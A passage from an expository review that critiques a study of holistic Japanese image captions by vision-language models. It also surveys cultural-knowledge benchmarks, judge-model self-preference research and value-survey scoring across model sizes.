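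In the reverse direction, Japanese captions translated into English fall to 16.26 percent, still 3.9 points above the English originals. Japanese culture could account for some of that gap, but translation evidently also leaves some Japanese ordering in the English text. English captions translated into Japanese and back rose too, to 15.20 percent, although no Japanese speaker helped write them. The fairer comparison is between the two sets of translated English captions, which differ by 1.06 points (16.26 − 15.20).

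With 5,000 captions in each set, the standard errors of the two rates are 0.52 and 0.51 points, and the standard error of the difference is

√(0.52² + 0.51²) = 0.73

The 1.06 points left for culture to explain are therefore about 1.5 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in seven. In Japanese text, the difference is reversed, with Japanese captions translated into English and back scoring 26.58 percent, about a point below the English captions translated into Japanese. Averaged over the two languages, the effect of who wrote the caption is close to zero.

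Japanese speakers wrote the Japanese captions used in this test, although the study describes them as "professionally translated". The captions come from a dataset described in *Cross-Lingual Image Caption Generation* (2016), for which Takashi Miyazaki and Nobuyuki Shimizu of Yahoo Japan had Japanese crowd workers look at the photographs and write captions. If the captions had been translated from the English ones, they would contain no Japanese point of view, and the match between 27.48 and 27.54 percent would show only that human and machine translators order words alike. Because they record what Japanese speakers chose to say, the test could have revealed a cultural difference, but it did not.

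A larger collection would allow a more precise test. *STAIR Captions* (Yoshikawa, Shigeto and Takeuchi, 2017) provides 820,310 Japanese captions for 164,062 COCO images, five per image. With one caption per image in each language, a difference of one point would be about eight times its standard error.

Another weakness, which more data would not fix, is that translation changes both the word order and the language the judge reads. GPT-4o may score Japanese text by a different standard than English, in which case some of the 15 points come from the judge rather than from grammar. Either way, culture can explain very little of the gap.

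### How far the models shift

GPT-4o comes closest to the human rate in Japanese, and the Gemma models come closest in English. Both change less between the two languages than people do. On the filtered COCO pictures, the human captions differ by 15.1 points between languages. GPT-4o's captions shift by 58 percent of that difference, and Gemma-3-27B's by about half of it.

Both models also shift less than the human English captions did when a machine translated them, even though translation needs no knowledge of how Japanese people look at pictures. This may be because Japanese grammar does not force a writer to begin with the background. For the zebra picture, GPT-4o wrote an ordinary Japanese sentence that names "several zebras" and then places them in something like a grassland. The models also often start with a stock phrase such as "in this photograph" before naming the subject, while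 the shorter human captions tend to put the location before the noun. Tajima and Duffield's "virtually guarantees" is therefore too strong, because Japanese makes it easy to begin with the background but leaves writers some choice.

A cultural habit could appear in that choice. To look for it, researchers could translate GPT-4o's English captions into Japanese and compare them with the captions it writes directly in Japanese. If the direct captions opened with the background more often than the translated ones, the model would be doing more than putting an English description into Japanese words. Repeating the test with several sizes of one model would show whether larger models do this more. Sabir and colleagues translated only the human captions.

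### Native speakers and judge models

Grammar cannot explain why GPT-4o has a higher holistic rate than VILA-JP in Japanese, because both models write in Japanese. The scoring method is a more plausible explanation. Sabir and colleagues had three native Japanese speakers label captions for 200 random COCO pictures, then gave the same captions to GPT-4o and to o3, a reasoning model OpenAI released in 2025. The table gives the holistic rates in percent.

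| Labelled by | VILA-JP | GPT-4o | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 15.33 | 17.75 | 2.42 |
| o3 | 19.00 | 26.50 | 7.50 |
| GPT-4o | 19.50 | 29.00 | 9.50 |

Sabir and colleagues take this as good agreement between people and the judge, GPT-4o. Both rank GPT-4o higher, but the difference the native speakers found is only a quarter as large as the one the judge found. If we treat the 200 pictures as the sample, the standard error of the native speakers' difference is about 3.7 points, so their labels are compatible with no difference between the models.

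GPT-4o and the native speakers labelled the same captions, so sampling can't explain their disagreement. Compared with the native speakers, GPT-4o labelled about 4 percentage points more of VILA-JP's captions as holistic and 11 points more of its own. Using GPT-4o as the judge therefore added about 7 points to its lead over VILA-JP. On the 1,000 random pictures that support the claim about size, GPT-4o led by 11.5 points.

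The native speakers' labels have problems too. Sabir and colleagues do not report how often the three speakers agreed, and some labels may be missing, because three complete sets of 200 labels could not average exactly 17.75 percent. Still, native speakers are better placed to judge whether the captions read like Japanese descriptions than a model that wrote half of them.

The disagreement also weakens the comparison with human captions, which GPT-4o labelled too. GPT-4o's Japanese captions score within about a point of the human ones when GPT-4o labels both. Its captions score 17.75 percent when native speakers label them, but the study reports no native speakers' labels for the human captions.

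Some of the published examples suggest the labels are not very consistent. VILA-JP described one picture as "white building's outside at, red umbrella hangs". The location comes first, as in the zebra caption, but the study lists the umbrella caption as object-first.

The choice of examples in the judge's prompt changed some of the models' rankings, and it affects Japanese rates more than English ones. On the filtered COCO pictures, Japanese rates were 3.0 to 7.6 points higher with balanced examples than with random ones. The English rates of GPT-4o and the two Gemma models changed by less than a point, while the rate for human English captions rose by 2.4 points. The translation test used only balanced examples, so the 15-point gap between human captions might well be smaller with random ones.

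### Whether GPT-4o favours itself

Judge models tend to overrate their own output, which researchers call self-preference. Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, measured it for image captions. Twelve models each wrote one English caption for each of 4,500 pictures, then scored the quality of all the captions, including their own. A high score for its own captions does not prove that a model is biased, because the captions may be good or the model may give high scores to all captions. Koyama and colleagues therefore took each judge's average score for each writer and adjusted these averages so that every judge had the same average and spread, then did the same for every writer. If a model's score for itself is still above zero, it rates its own captions more highly than the other judges do.

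All 12 models scored above zero, with InternVL2.5-8B the highest at about 3.0. GPT-4o was near the bottom, at 0.55 when the judges had human captions for reference and 1.08 when they did not. This is somewhat reassuring about GPT-4o as a judge, although these scores were for quality, while Sabir and colleagues asked for one of two labels.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, studied a task closer to labelling, in which a judge gives a yes-or-no verdict on whether an output meets a criterion. They used criteria that a program can check to identify outputs that failed. They then divided how often each judge wrongly passed its own failures by how often it wrongly passed those of unrelated models. On coding problems, the ratio was clearly above 1 for eight of the 12 judges, and for GPT-5 it was 20. On simple writing rules,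 such as using no commas, nearly all the ratios were between 1 and 1.5, and only two were clearly above 1. The study did not test GPT-4o.

When AI models judge answers, much of their apparent preference for their own may come from uncertainty. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that models tend to get questions wrong when they are uncertain about them, and are then also uncertain when judging the answers. The researchers repeated four earlier sets of experiments, but replaced the judge's own wrong answer with an equally wrong one from another model. The judges often preferred that answer too. On average, uncertainty accounted for 89.6 percent of the measured self-preference, and about half of the earlier results were no longer statistically significant.

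Self-preference is not an obvious explanation for GPT-4o's labels, because "holistic" describes a caption without praising it, unlike a pass or a high score. GPT-4o also labels its own *English* captions holistic more often than Gemma's, which makes it look less like an American writer. It seems more likely that many captions mention both an object and its setting early on, and that GPT-4o labels these borderline cases differently from Japanese readers. If its own captions include more of these cases, its rate of holistic captions will be too high even without favouritism.

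Switching the judge to o3 reduces the difference between the two models only from 9.5 to 7.5 points, but this doesn't settle the question because o3 comes from the same company as GPT-4o and may share its biases. A judge from another developer would be a better check. Koyama and colleagues found that combining several judges greatly reduced self-preference in caption scores, and Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote reduced but didn't eliminate it. Several models could still make the same mistakes about what counts as a holistic Japanese sentence, so native speakers would have to label a sample too.

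### The photographs of Japan

Sabir and colleagues report that GPT-4o's Japanese captions go from 26 percent holistic on 1,000 COCO pictures to 73 percent on their photographs of Japan. They attribute the 47-point rise to the pictures' cultural content. But GPT-4o's English captions also become more holistic between the same two sets, rising 37 points from 20.8 to 57.6 percent. Most of the increase is therefore an effect of the pictures that occurs in both languages.

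How the researchers chose the photographs probably explains much of it. They started with 6,435 pictures by a single photographer, used a smaller OpenAI model to remove those containing screens, posters or signs, and deleted near-duplicates, which left 3,759. From these they picked 1,000 by hand, with what they call "the same ratio" of scenes dominated by an object and scenes dominated by a background. If that means equal numbers, about half of the pictures had no dominant object for a caption to start with. Someone who always began with the most prominent thing would then get a holistic rate of about 50 percent in any language. The English captions of GPT-4o and the Gemma models score between 54 and 59 percent.

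COCO is a poor baseline for this comparison because many of its pictures show one obvious object, especially after the filtering. Any difference between the two sets could therefore come from the type of scene rather than the country photographed. A fair test would match street scenes in Osaka with street scenes in Ohio that have equally prominent objects.

The selection does not explain why Japanese captions score higher than English ones on the same photographs. But for GPT-4o, the size of that difference depends heavily on the judge's examples.

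### Languages that could separate grammar from culture

As a control, Sabir and colleagues had GPT-4o caption the filtered COCO pictures in Spanish. The holistic rate was 19.12 percent, almost the same as the 19.80 percent for English and well below the 28.64 percent for Japanese. They present this as support for a contrast between Western languages and Japanese.

The result shows that, on these pictures, switching GPT-4o from English to another language does not always raise the rate. It can't separate culture from grammar, however, because both explanations predict a low rate for Spanish. Spain and Latin America are Western in the sense that matters to Nisbett's theory, and Spanish, like English, puts the cat first in "a cat on a sofa".

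A useful control would be a language for which grammar and culture predict different results. Turkish, like Japanese, puts the main word of a phrase last, but Turkey has no Confucian tradition. If grammar drives the holistic rate, Turkish captions should look like Japanese ones, and if East Asian culture drives it, they should look more like English ones. Chinese would test the reverse case, because China is central to Nisbett's theory but Chinese verbs come before their objects, as in English.

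Neither test would fully separate grammar from culture. Chinese places descriptions before nouns even though it places verbs before objects, so "the book that you like most" becomes "you most like book". Many captions are little more than a noun with a description attached, and in those the Chinese word order would match the Japanese. The comparison would work better if the prompt asked for full sentences with a verb. Turkey is not culturally neutral, since earlier research found different degrees of holistic attention among its farming and herding communities.

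Tajima and Duffield have already made the Chinese comparison in people. They asked 43 Japanese, 44 Chinese and 33 English speakers to write descriptions of three storybook pictures. The Japanese speakers put some context before the main event in an average of 2.86 of the three descriptions, the Chinese speakers in 2.33 and the English speakers in 1.55. All the differences were significant. On this measure, which is the closest to the holistic rate, the Chinese speakers were slightly nearer to the Japanese than to the English. Tajima and Duffield emphasise a split between Chinese and Japanese speakers, which is much clearer in the number of background details people mentioned.

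Rhode, Voyer and Gleibs (2016), in *Does Language Matter?*, ran a similar study online with 30 speakers each of Korean, Chinese and English. Korean has much the same word order as Japanese. The Korean speakers mentioned 10.97 pieces of background information on average, the Chinese speakers 7.70 and the English speakers 5.10. The groups did not differ in how well they remembered the backgrounds, although Tajima and Duffield had found a difference. Rhode and colleagues acknowledge that the Korean participants may simply have been more thorough, because the task had no time limit.

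In both studies, the Chinese speakers fall between the other groups on at least one measure. This would be expected if grammar caused the differences, because Chinese word order is a mixture. But the same pattern would appear if East Asian culture and a Japanese or Korean type of grammar each contributed to the differences. Rhode and colleagues favour a combination of culture and grammar, and suggest studying Turkish speakers and Korean-English bilinguals next. The equivalent experiment would be far easier to run on vision-language models, because one model can caption the same pictures in all of these languages.

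### Whether grammar carries culture

Sabir and colleagues could reply that grammar and culture should not be separated. They list word order among the influences on a caption's style, and say that models absorb cultural behaviour along with the structure of a language. Tajima and Duffield give some support for this view. According to them, Japanese listeners often find it abrupt or rude when a speaker starts with the main point, and a remark sounds more polite the more background comes first. That makes the order as much a social convention as a grammatical one. If Japanese readers expect the beach before the motorcycle, a model that puts the beach first has matched their style, whether the order comes from grammar or culture.

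This reply is good enough for fidelity in style, but the claim about model size concerns "cultural reasoning patterns", which are more than word order. If Japanese grammar reflects a way of seeing, Japanese speakers should also mention different things, and the difference should remain after translation into English. The holistic rate would miss most of this difference because it depends on what comes first in a description.

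The seven-language caption study uses a measure that ignores order. A later version of that work, *Semantic and Expressive Variation in Image Captions Across Languages* (Ye, Santy and colleagues, 2023), applied the same method to captions that people had written for the same photographs. The table gives the average counts per photograph for five of the languages.

| Language | Objects | Relations | Attributes |
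|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2.59 | 1.54 | 1.27 |
| German | 3.16 | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Chinese | 2.99 | 1.71 | 2.01 |
| Korean | 2.71 | 1.59 | 1.46 |
| Japanese | 3.41 | 1.99 | 2.47 |

The Japanese captions contain about 30 percent more objects and relations than the English ones, and nearly twice as many attributes. Word order can't produce these differences. The Japanese speakers in this dataset did describe more of the picture, which gives some support to the cultural explanation.

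Neither grammar nor a shared East Asian outlook seems to explain the differences between languages well. Korean has nearly the same word order as Japanese, but the Korean captions are close to the English ones. The German captions contain more objects and relations than the Chinese or Korean captions do. The large number of attributes in the Japanese captions also fits poorly with Nisbett's theory, which associates attention to an object's attributes with Westerners. Some of the variation may come from individual annotators, because a few conscientious ones can raise the average for a whole language.

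Models can learn these differences in content, but translation does not supply them. Buettner and Kovashka (2024), in *Quantifying the Gaps Between Translation and Native Perception in Training*, trained models to match pictures with German captions. Training on captions by German speakers gave different results from training on English captions translated into German by people or machines. Making the translated captions more varied improved recall by an average of 1.3 points but did not close the gap. Nisbett's theory groups German and English speakers together as Western, yet they differ in what they say about pictures. A model that learned Japanese mostly from translated English captions could match the holistic rate of Japanese speakers and still leave out things those speakers would mention.

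## Benchmarks of cultural knowledge across many vision-language models

Sabir and colleagues' claim about style is based on three models. Researchers have compared far more models on benchmarks of cultural knowledge, which are fixed sets of questions with a rule for scoring the answers. A question might show a bowl of soup and ask for its Polish name, or show a festival and ask which country holds it. A few benchmarks also cover social norms. In Japan, for example, a plate decorated with four fish, but not three, is an offensive gift because the word for "four" sounds like the word for "death".

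These benchmarks are relevant to Sabir and colleagues' explanation even though they do not test style. If greater capacity helps a model with the order of a caption, it should help at least as much with storing facts about food and festivals.

Ranking models from different families, even many of them, shows only a correlation between size and score, with the same confounds as Sabir and colleagues' comparison. These confounds can also hide an effect of size. If a small model is a year newer than a large one, for example, better training may cancel out the large one's advantage. Several of the benchmarks are more informative because they also include two or more sizes from one family.

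### Everyday knowledge in 16 regions

*BLEnD-Vis* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on everyday knowledge about topics such as food, sport, school and holidays in 16 countries and regions. It used 313 question templates from an existing text benchmark, all with answers that can appear in a picture. Each fact comes in three question forms, all in English with four answer options. The original form names a region and asks, for example, for a popular dessert there. The rephrased form names the dessert and asks for the region. The picture form shows the dessert, calls it only "this food" and asks for the region. An image generator made the 4,916 pictures.

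The researchers ranked the models by how often they answered both the rephrased and the picture form of a question correctly. Guessing would achieve this about 6 percent of the time. In both model families tested at two sizes, the larger model did better. Qwen2.5-VL scored 46.08 percent with 7 billion parameters and 53.59 percent with 32 billion. LLaVA-1.6 scored 37.40 percent with 7 billion and 41.03 percent with 13 billion.

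Most of the Qwen improvement came from text. The larger model scored 8.3 points higher on the rephrased questions but only 1.1 points higher on the picture questions, where the smaller model already got 84.91 percent right. LLaVA's gains on the two question types were about equal.

Across model families, larger models do not consistently score higher. The table lists the 11 open models and omits GPT-4o, which scored highest at 60.83 percent, because its size is unknown. Rank 1 is the highest score or the largest size, and models of equal size share the average of their ranks.

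| Model | Labelled size (billions) | Score (%) | Score rank | Rank by labelled size | Rank by total size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 32 | 53.59 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Kimi-VL | 2.8 | 48.51 | 2 | 9.5 | 2.5 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision | 11 | 48.01 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7 | 46.08 | 4 | 7 | 9 |
| Molmo-7B-D | 7 | 42.89 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| InternVL3-8B | 8 | 42.27 | 6 | 5 | 7 |
| LLaVA-1.6-13B | 13 | 41.03 | 7 | 2 | 4 |
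| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 7 | 37.40 | 8 | 7 | 9 |
| PaliGemma2-10B | 10 | 37.18 | 9 | 4 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-VL2-small | 2.8 | 24.89 | 10 | 9.5 | 2.5 |
| NVILA-2B | 2 | 23.57 | 11 | 11 | 11 |

A rank correlation measures how well two orders agree. It is 1 if they match exactly, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. The usual formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models. Using the labelled sizes, the squared differences add up to 121.5, so ρ is 1 − 729/1320, or 0.45. An exact correction for ties lowers it to 0.44.

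With only 11 models, a correlation at least this far from zero would occur about one time in six even if size and score were unrelated. It would need to be about 0.62 to reach the usual threshold for significance, and a rough 95 percent confidence interval runs from −0.2 to 0.8. The ranking is therefore compatible with both no relationship between size and score and a strong one. Tan and colleagues conclude that scale does not reliably predict performance, which is a fair warning to anyone choosing among these models but does not show that size has little effect.

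LLaVA-1.6-13B ranks well below what its size would predict, probably because it is older than Kimi-VL and the Qwen models. PaliGemma2-10B, another exception, probably encoded more knowledge than its answers showed, since fine-tuning on text questions alone raised its score on held-out picture questions from 52.67 to 92.60 percent.

### Active and total parameters

Kimi-VL and DeepSeek-VL2-small are mixture-of-experts models that each have about 16 billion parameters in total but use only 2.8 billion for any given word. Kimi-VL is labeled with the smaller number and comes second among the open models, which makes it look like the best counterexample to the idea that size matters.

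Counted that way, Kimi-VL is one of the largest models in the group, and its high score is unsurprising. DeepSeek-VL2-small becomes the exception, because it is about as large as Kimi-VL but scores about half as high. By coincidence, the squared differences again add up to 121.5, so the correlation is still 0.45. Leaving out both models raises the correlation to 0.52, which is not significant with nine models.

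The total parameter count seems to be a better guide to factual knowledge than the active count, because a model can store facts in all of its parameters even though it uses only some at a time. *PUMA* (Dadas, Perełkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) provides a way to check this. It contains 900 tasks in Polish, 300 of which are about pictures and require knowledge of Poland. One asks which ruler's mint struck a coin, and another asks for the names of eight soups in order. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in two of the three picture categories for the Qwen3.5 family, which Alibaba released in 2026.

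| Model | Total parameters (billions) | Active parameters (billions) | History and culture | Geography and environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4 | 4 | 11 | 7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9 | 9 | 10 | 8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 27 | 27 | 24 | 18 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 35 | 3 | 23 | 22 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 122 | 10 | 35 | 29 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 397 | 17 | 51 | 51 |

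These models' scores follow the total number of parameters much more closely than the number used at a time. The 35-billion-parameter model uses only 3 billion at a time, but it does about as well as the 27-billion model, which uses them all, and much better than the 4-billion model. The 122-billion model, which uses 10 billion at a time, beats the 9-billion model by 25 points on history and 21 on geography. Each category has only 100 questions, so differences of less than about ten points could be chance, but these two are much larger.

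Dadas and colleagues' all-or-nothing scoring makes the rise look steeper than it might otherwise. A model gets no credit for naming seven of the eight soups, so one that recognised each soup 90 percent of the time would pass that question only 43 percent of the time. But the rise also appears in their alternative scores, which give partial credit. On history and culture, these go from 6.5 for the smallest Qwen3.5 model to 56.5 for the largest.

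Other model families in the same benchmark show how much the result depends on training. Google's Gemma 4 improves on geography from 4 percent in its smallest version to 47 percent with 31 billion parameters, which is 18 points ahead of the 122-billion Qwen model. InternVL3.5 improves only from 4 percent with 8 billion parameters to 11 percent with 38 billion. LLaVA-PLLuM-12B, built for Polish, answers 18 percent of the history questions correctly, while the 38-billion InternVL model answers 5 percent.

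### What larger models are better at

A larger model might do better on cultural questions because it is better at reading pictures or following instructions. The second Polish benchmark helps separate these abilities. In *Jako Tako or Fluent?*, Kołos, Statkiewicz and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,366 questions about 1,117 pictures, nearly 30 percent of them from annotators' private collections. They tested three sizes of Qwen3.5 with and without "thinking", a mode in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. The table gives accuracy in percent, and the last two columns are from the thinking mode.

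| Model | Overall, without thinking | Overall, with thinking | Culture and tradition | Image understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 37.59 | 47.00 | 43.32 | 79.55 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 47.19 | 55.65 | 57.24 | 82.97 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 58.25 | 71.45 | 74.99 | 86.58 |

Accuracy rises by 32 points from the smallest model to the largest on culture and tradition, but by only 7 on general image understanding. The smallest model can already interpret most of the pictures, so it probably struggles mainly because it knows less about Poland. Scores near 80 percent leave less room for improvement, but that probably doesn't fully explain such a large difference.

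Thinking before answering made up for much of the difference in size. The 9-billion-parameter model with thinking matched the 27-billion-parameter model without it, and the 27-billion-parameter model with thinking came within three points of the largest model without it. Small models may therefore contain some knowledge that they fail to use when they answer immediately.

Kołos and colleagues also translated 465 of the questions into English. The 9-billion Qwen model scored 8.3 points higher in English than in Polish, while the largest Qwen model, with thinking turned on, scored about 7 points lower in English. Larger models may be better at using what they learned in Polish, which would support Sabir and colleagues' argument. Most of the other strong models also did worse in English, though GPT-5.4 did better. The two small models built for Polish did better in Polish, so training on Polish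 data can apparently produce the same advantage in small models.

The benefit of model size looks less certain for social norms. Yerukola, Harel-Canada and colleagues (2026), in *NORMVIZ*, made 3,272 pairs of pictures that differ in one culturally relevant detail, such as the number of fish on a plate. A model has to say whether the behaviour in each picture is culturally significant, inappropriate or neutral in a given country, and it scores only if it gets both pictures in a pair right. Random guessing would get about 11 percent of pairs right.

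Qwen2.5-VL improved from 18.3 percent with 3 billion parameters to 23.0 percent with 7 billion, and Qwen3-VL improved from 14.9 percent with 4 billion to 19.6 percent with 8 billion. InternVL fell slightly, from 13.4 percent with 2 billion to 12.9 percent with 8 billion, but both scores are too close to guessing to show much about scaling. The best of the 21 models, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, reached only 25.3 percent. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL scored about the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which reached 22.7 percent.

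When Yerukola and colleagues replaced each picture with a written description, GPT-5.2 rose to 45.3 percent and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL model to 32.7 percent. The gap between the two sizes of Qwen3-VL doubled, from 4.7 to 9.5 points. Scores on pictures seem to understate the larger models' knowledge of the norms. As in the BLEnD-Vis results for Qwen2.5-VL, some of the benefit of size appears only when the question is entirely in text.

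### The newest models and the least documented regions

Scores on the Polish picture questions have risen quickly. In PUMA, GPT-4o, from 2024, answered 41 percent of the history questions and 48 percent of the geography questions correctly. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 74 percent on history and 77 percent on geography, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 76 and 85, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro led on history with 82 and scored 85 on geography. GPT-5.5's scores were slightly lower because it refused to answer 11 of the 300 picture questions, mostly about recognisable people.

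None of these companies has disclosed how large its models are, so the improvement cannot be attributed to size. The largest open model in the benchmark, Kimi-K3, has 2.8 trillion parameters. It scored 55 percent on history and 60 percent on geography, only 4 and 9 points more than a Qwen model with a seventh as many parameters. With 100 questions in each category, both differences could be due to chance.

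Both Polish benchmarks cover only Poland, so they cannot show whether the gains are as large for other parts of the world. Even within Poland, the models that Kołos and colleagues tested scored lowest on dialect and regional vocabulary. Across the three forms of question in BLEnD-Vis, the 12 models averaged 74.4 percent accuracy for the United States, 70.6 for China, 46.9 for Algeria and 46.8 for North Korea.

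*GIMMICK*, an earlier benchmark by Schneider, Holtermann and colleagues, compared these regional gaps by model size. It tested 20 vision-language models and 11 text-only models using UNESCO's records of 728 traditions from 144 countries. One task asks open questions about a picture, such as the name of something it shows. The table gives the relative drop in accuracy on that task from questions about Western Europe and North America to questions about sub-Saharan Africa.

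| Group | Vision-language models in the group | Relative drop (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 4 billion parameters | 5 | 63 |
| 7 to 11 billion | 6 | 64 |
| 26 to 38 billion | 2 | 51 |
| 72 to 78 billion | 2 | 55 |
| Closed models, size unknown | 5 | 42 |

The gap generally shrinks as models get larger, but not steadily, and two of the groups contain only two models. The best model, GPT-4o, still answered only about a quarter of these questions correctly. Accuracy varied as much by subject as by region, with the closed models averaging 30 percent on questions about food but only 8 percent on questions about rituals.

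Schneider and colleagues report a correlation between model size and score for each of their six tasks. It is highest for open questions about pictures (0.62) and lowest for choosing the part of the world a tradition comes from (0.16). Size may matter most for rare, specific facts, since even small models can usually recognise a broad region. But the researchers had to guess the sizes of the five closed models, using 500 billion parameters for two and a trillion for the other three. Since closed models also scored best on several tasks, the correlations partly reflect the advantage of commercial products.

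The study marks all six correlations as statistically significant, although a correlation of 0.16 would be far from significant with 31 independent models. Presumably the calculation counted each model several times, perhaps once per region. That would make the evidence look stronger than it is, because six scores from one model are not six independent tests of the effect of size.

The same study also compares two models of the same size. Asked to describe an Asian or Pacific tradition from its name alone, the text-only Qwen2.5-72B scored 50.6 out of 100, while the vision-language model Qwen2-VL-72B scored 40.0. Schneider and colleagues suggest that the second model lost some of its cultural knowledge in learning to process images. The cause is uncertain because the two models also belong to different generations of Qwen, but the difference is larger than some of the gains from doubling a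 model's parameters.

### Turning descriptions back into pictures

All of these benchmarks score answers to questions. *Polytropos* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study from November, tests descriptions, which is closer to Sabir and colleagues' subject. Models described objects from the Metropolitan Museum of Art and the J. Paul Getty Museum in English, and an image generator made a picture from each description. GPT-4.1-mini then looked at the picture, without seeing the text, and named the culture the object came from. Another model checked that answer against the museum's records. A description of a Japanese print, for example, succeeds if the resulting picture is identified as Japanese.

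The study compares five models on 374 objects. LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, scored 54.81 percent. The four closed models were Gemini 3 Flash (54.55), Gemini 2.5 Flash (55.88), Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (57.75) and GPT-4.1-mini (59.09). The open model got one more object right than Gemini 3 Flash and 16 fewer than GPT-4.1-mini.

The models received the museum's catalogue information about each object as well as its photograph, so they may have repeated what they read without recognising anything in the photograph. The result therefore might not show that 8 billion parameters are enough to convey an object's culture. GPT-4.1-mini, the leading model, also named the cultures, so it may have had an advantage in recognising the kinds of details it puts into its own descriptions.

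The closed models' sizes are undisclosed, so their scores can't be plotted against size. Flash-Lite is presumably smaller than Gemini 2.5 Flash, yet it scored about two points higher, a difference of seven objects. Jiang and colleagues began with 15 models but dropped ten because more than a tenth of each model's descriptions failed an automatic check for grammar, coherence and completeness. The ten included the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, which passed only 34 percent of the time, as well as GPT-5.4 and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini. Dropping the two GPT models removed one of the study's few chances to compare sizes within a family.

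A higher score also doesn't necessarily mean a more faithful description, because a model that relied on stereotypes could do very well on this test. GPT-4.1-mini named the right culture for only 52.14 percent of the original photographs, less than for the pictures made from any model's descriptions. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the descriptions make objects look more typical of their culture than they are. In their examples, models described a Chinese figure seen from behind as facing forward and described visible yellow as gold.

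The researchers also tested whether the specific object was still recognisable in the generated pictures. GPT-4.1-mini claimed to recognise one in 0.49 percent of them, compared with 2.67 percent of the photographs. Those figures probably reflect GPT-4.1-mini's limited ability to identify objects more than the quality of the descriptions, because it correctly identified only three of the 374 photographs. Descriptions by museum staff, available for 230 of the objects, conveyed the culture no better than the models' descriptions did. The staff's scored 52.17 percent and the models' scored 52.61 to 57.83 percent.

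The region an object came from mattered far more than which model described it. Averaged over the five describing models, GPT-4.1-mini named the right culture for 86.4 percent of the pictures based on East Asian objects and 32.8 percent of those based on objects from the Americas, often mistaking work from the Americas for European work. This 53.6-point gap is almost as large as the 55.0-point gap for the original photographs, and about 12 times the difference between the best and worst describing models.

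## Value surveys and psychological tests given to models of different sizes

Researchers test how well models reproduce a culture's values by giving them survey questions. Most use the World Values Survey, a questionnaire about family, religion, work and politics that people in dozens of countries have answered.

### Scoring one survey question

One question asks how far people agree that being a housewife is just as fulfilling as working for pay. Suppose that in some country 20 percent agree strongly, 40 percent agree, 30 percent disagree and 10 percent disagree strongly. A language model can assign a probability to each answer, and suppose one model's probabilities are 60, 20, 10 and 10 percent. (All of these figures are invented.)

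Yadav, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Words*, compare such sets of numbers using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far each set lies from the average of the two. Here the average is 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent. If p is the country's share for an answer, q is the model's and m is the average, then

similarity = 1 − ½ Σ p log₂(p/m) − ½ Σ q log₂(q/m)

where Σ adds up the four answers. The first sum is −0.200 + 0.166 + 0.175 + 0, or 0.141. The second is 0.351 − 0.117 − 0.100 + 0, or 0.134. Taking half of each from 1 leaves a similarity of 0.86. Identical answers would score 1 and answers with no overlap would score 0. The researchers then average the scores over all the questions.

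A high score requires no knowledge of the country. A model that gave each of the four answers 25 percent would score 0.96 on this question, while one that correctly picked "agree" as the most common answer, but gave it 100 percent, would score only 0.60. The score therefore depends heavily on how widely a model spreads its probabilities, and models can differ in this for reasons unrelated to culture. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025) point out in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* that models' probabilities are usually much more concentrated on a few answers than people's responses are.

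### Three sizes of LLaVA

Yadav and colleagues tested LLaVA models with 13, 34 and 72 billion parameters on ten countries. In one condition, they told the model that it was someone from a particular country. In the other, they showed it a picture of something from the country, such as a festival or a local dish, and asked it to guess the country before answering. They chose pictures whose country LLaVA could identify. The table gives the similarity averaged over the ten countries.

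| Parameters (billions) | Country named | Picture shown |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 34 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| 72 | 0.65 | 0.67 |

The mid-sized model does best. With country names, it beats the largest model in nine countries and ties in Vietnam. With pictures, it beats it in all ten. These results refute the rule that a bigger model always matches a population better.

The LLaVA results do not isolate the effect of size, because each LLaVA model contains a different language model. The smallest uses Vicuna, which is based on Meta's Llama; the middle one uses a version of Yi, from the Chinese company 01.AI; and the largest uses Alibaba's Qwen1.5. The three share a design and a type of image encoder, but their language models come from different families. The 72-billion-parameter model may have had less suitable training, or it may concentrate its probabilities more. In the invented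 example, that concentration alone could change the score by far more than the 0.04 that separates the two larger models.

Each country's share of the training data does not obviously explain the scores either. The smallest model matched Brazil and Mexico (both 0.60) better than the United States (0.54), although English text dominates most training data. The middle model matched Pakistan and the United States equally well.

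Pictures made little difference on average but a large difference on some topics. Pictures of China raised the smallest model's similarity on social values by 43.7 percent and lowered it on gender and LGBTQ questions by 30.9 percent. Yadav and colleagues also used photographs of families at home. On social values, family photographs from richer countries raised the three models' scores by 33.5, 9.8 and 0.4 percent, in order of size. On politics the order reversed, with changes of −5.2, 3.5 and 11.8 percent. Sensitivity to cultural cues in pictures evidently doesn't rise or fall consistently with model size.

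### Six sizes of Qwen2.5

Liu and colleagues provide a better test of size, though only for text. They used 144 opinion questions from the survey's latest wave, which covers 66 countries and regions with more than 1,000 respondents in each. Each model wrote out the predicted percentage of people choosing each answer, so the scores did not depend on the model's internal probabilities.

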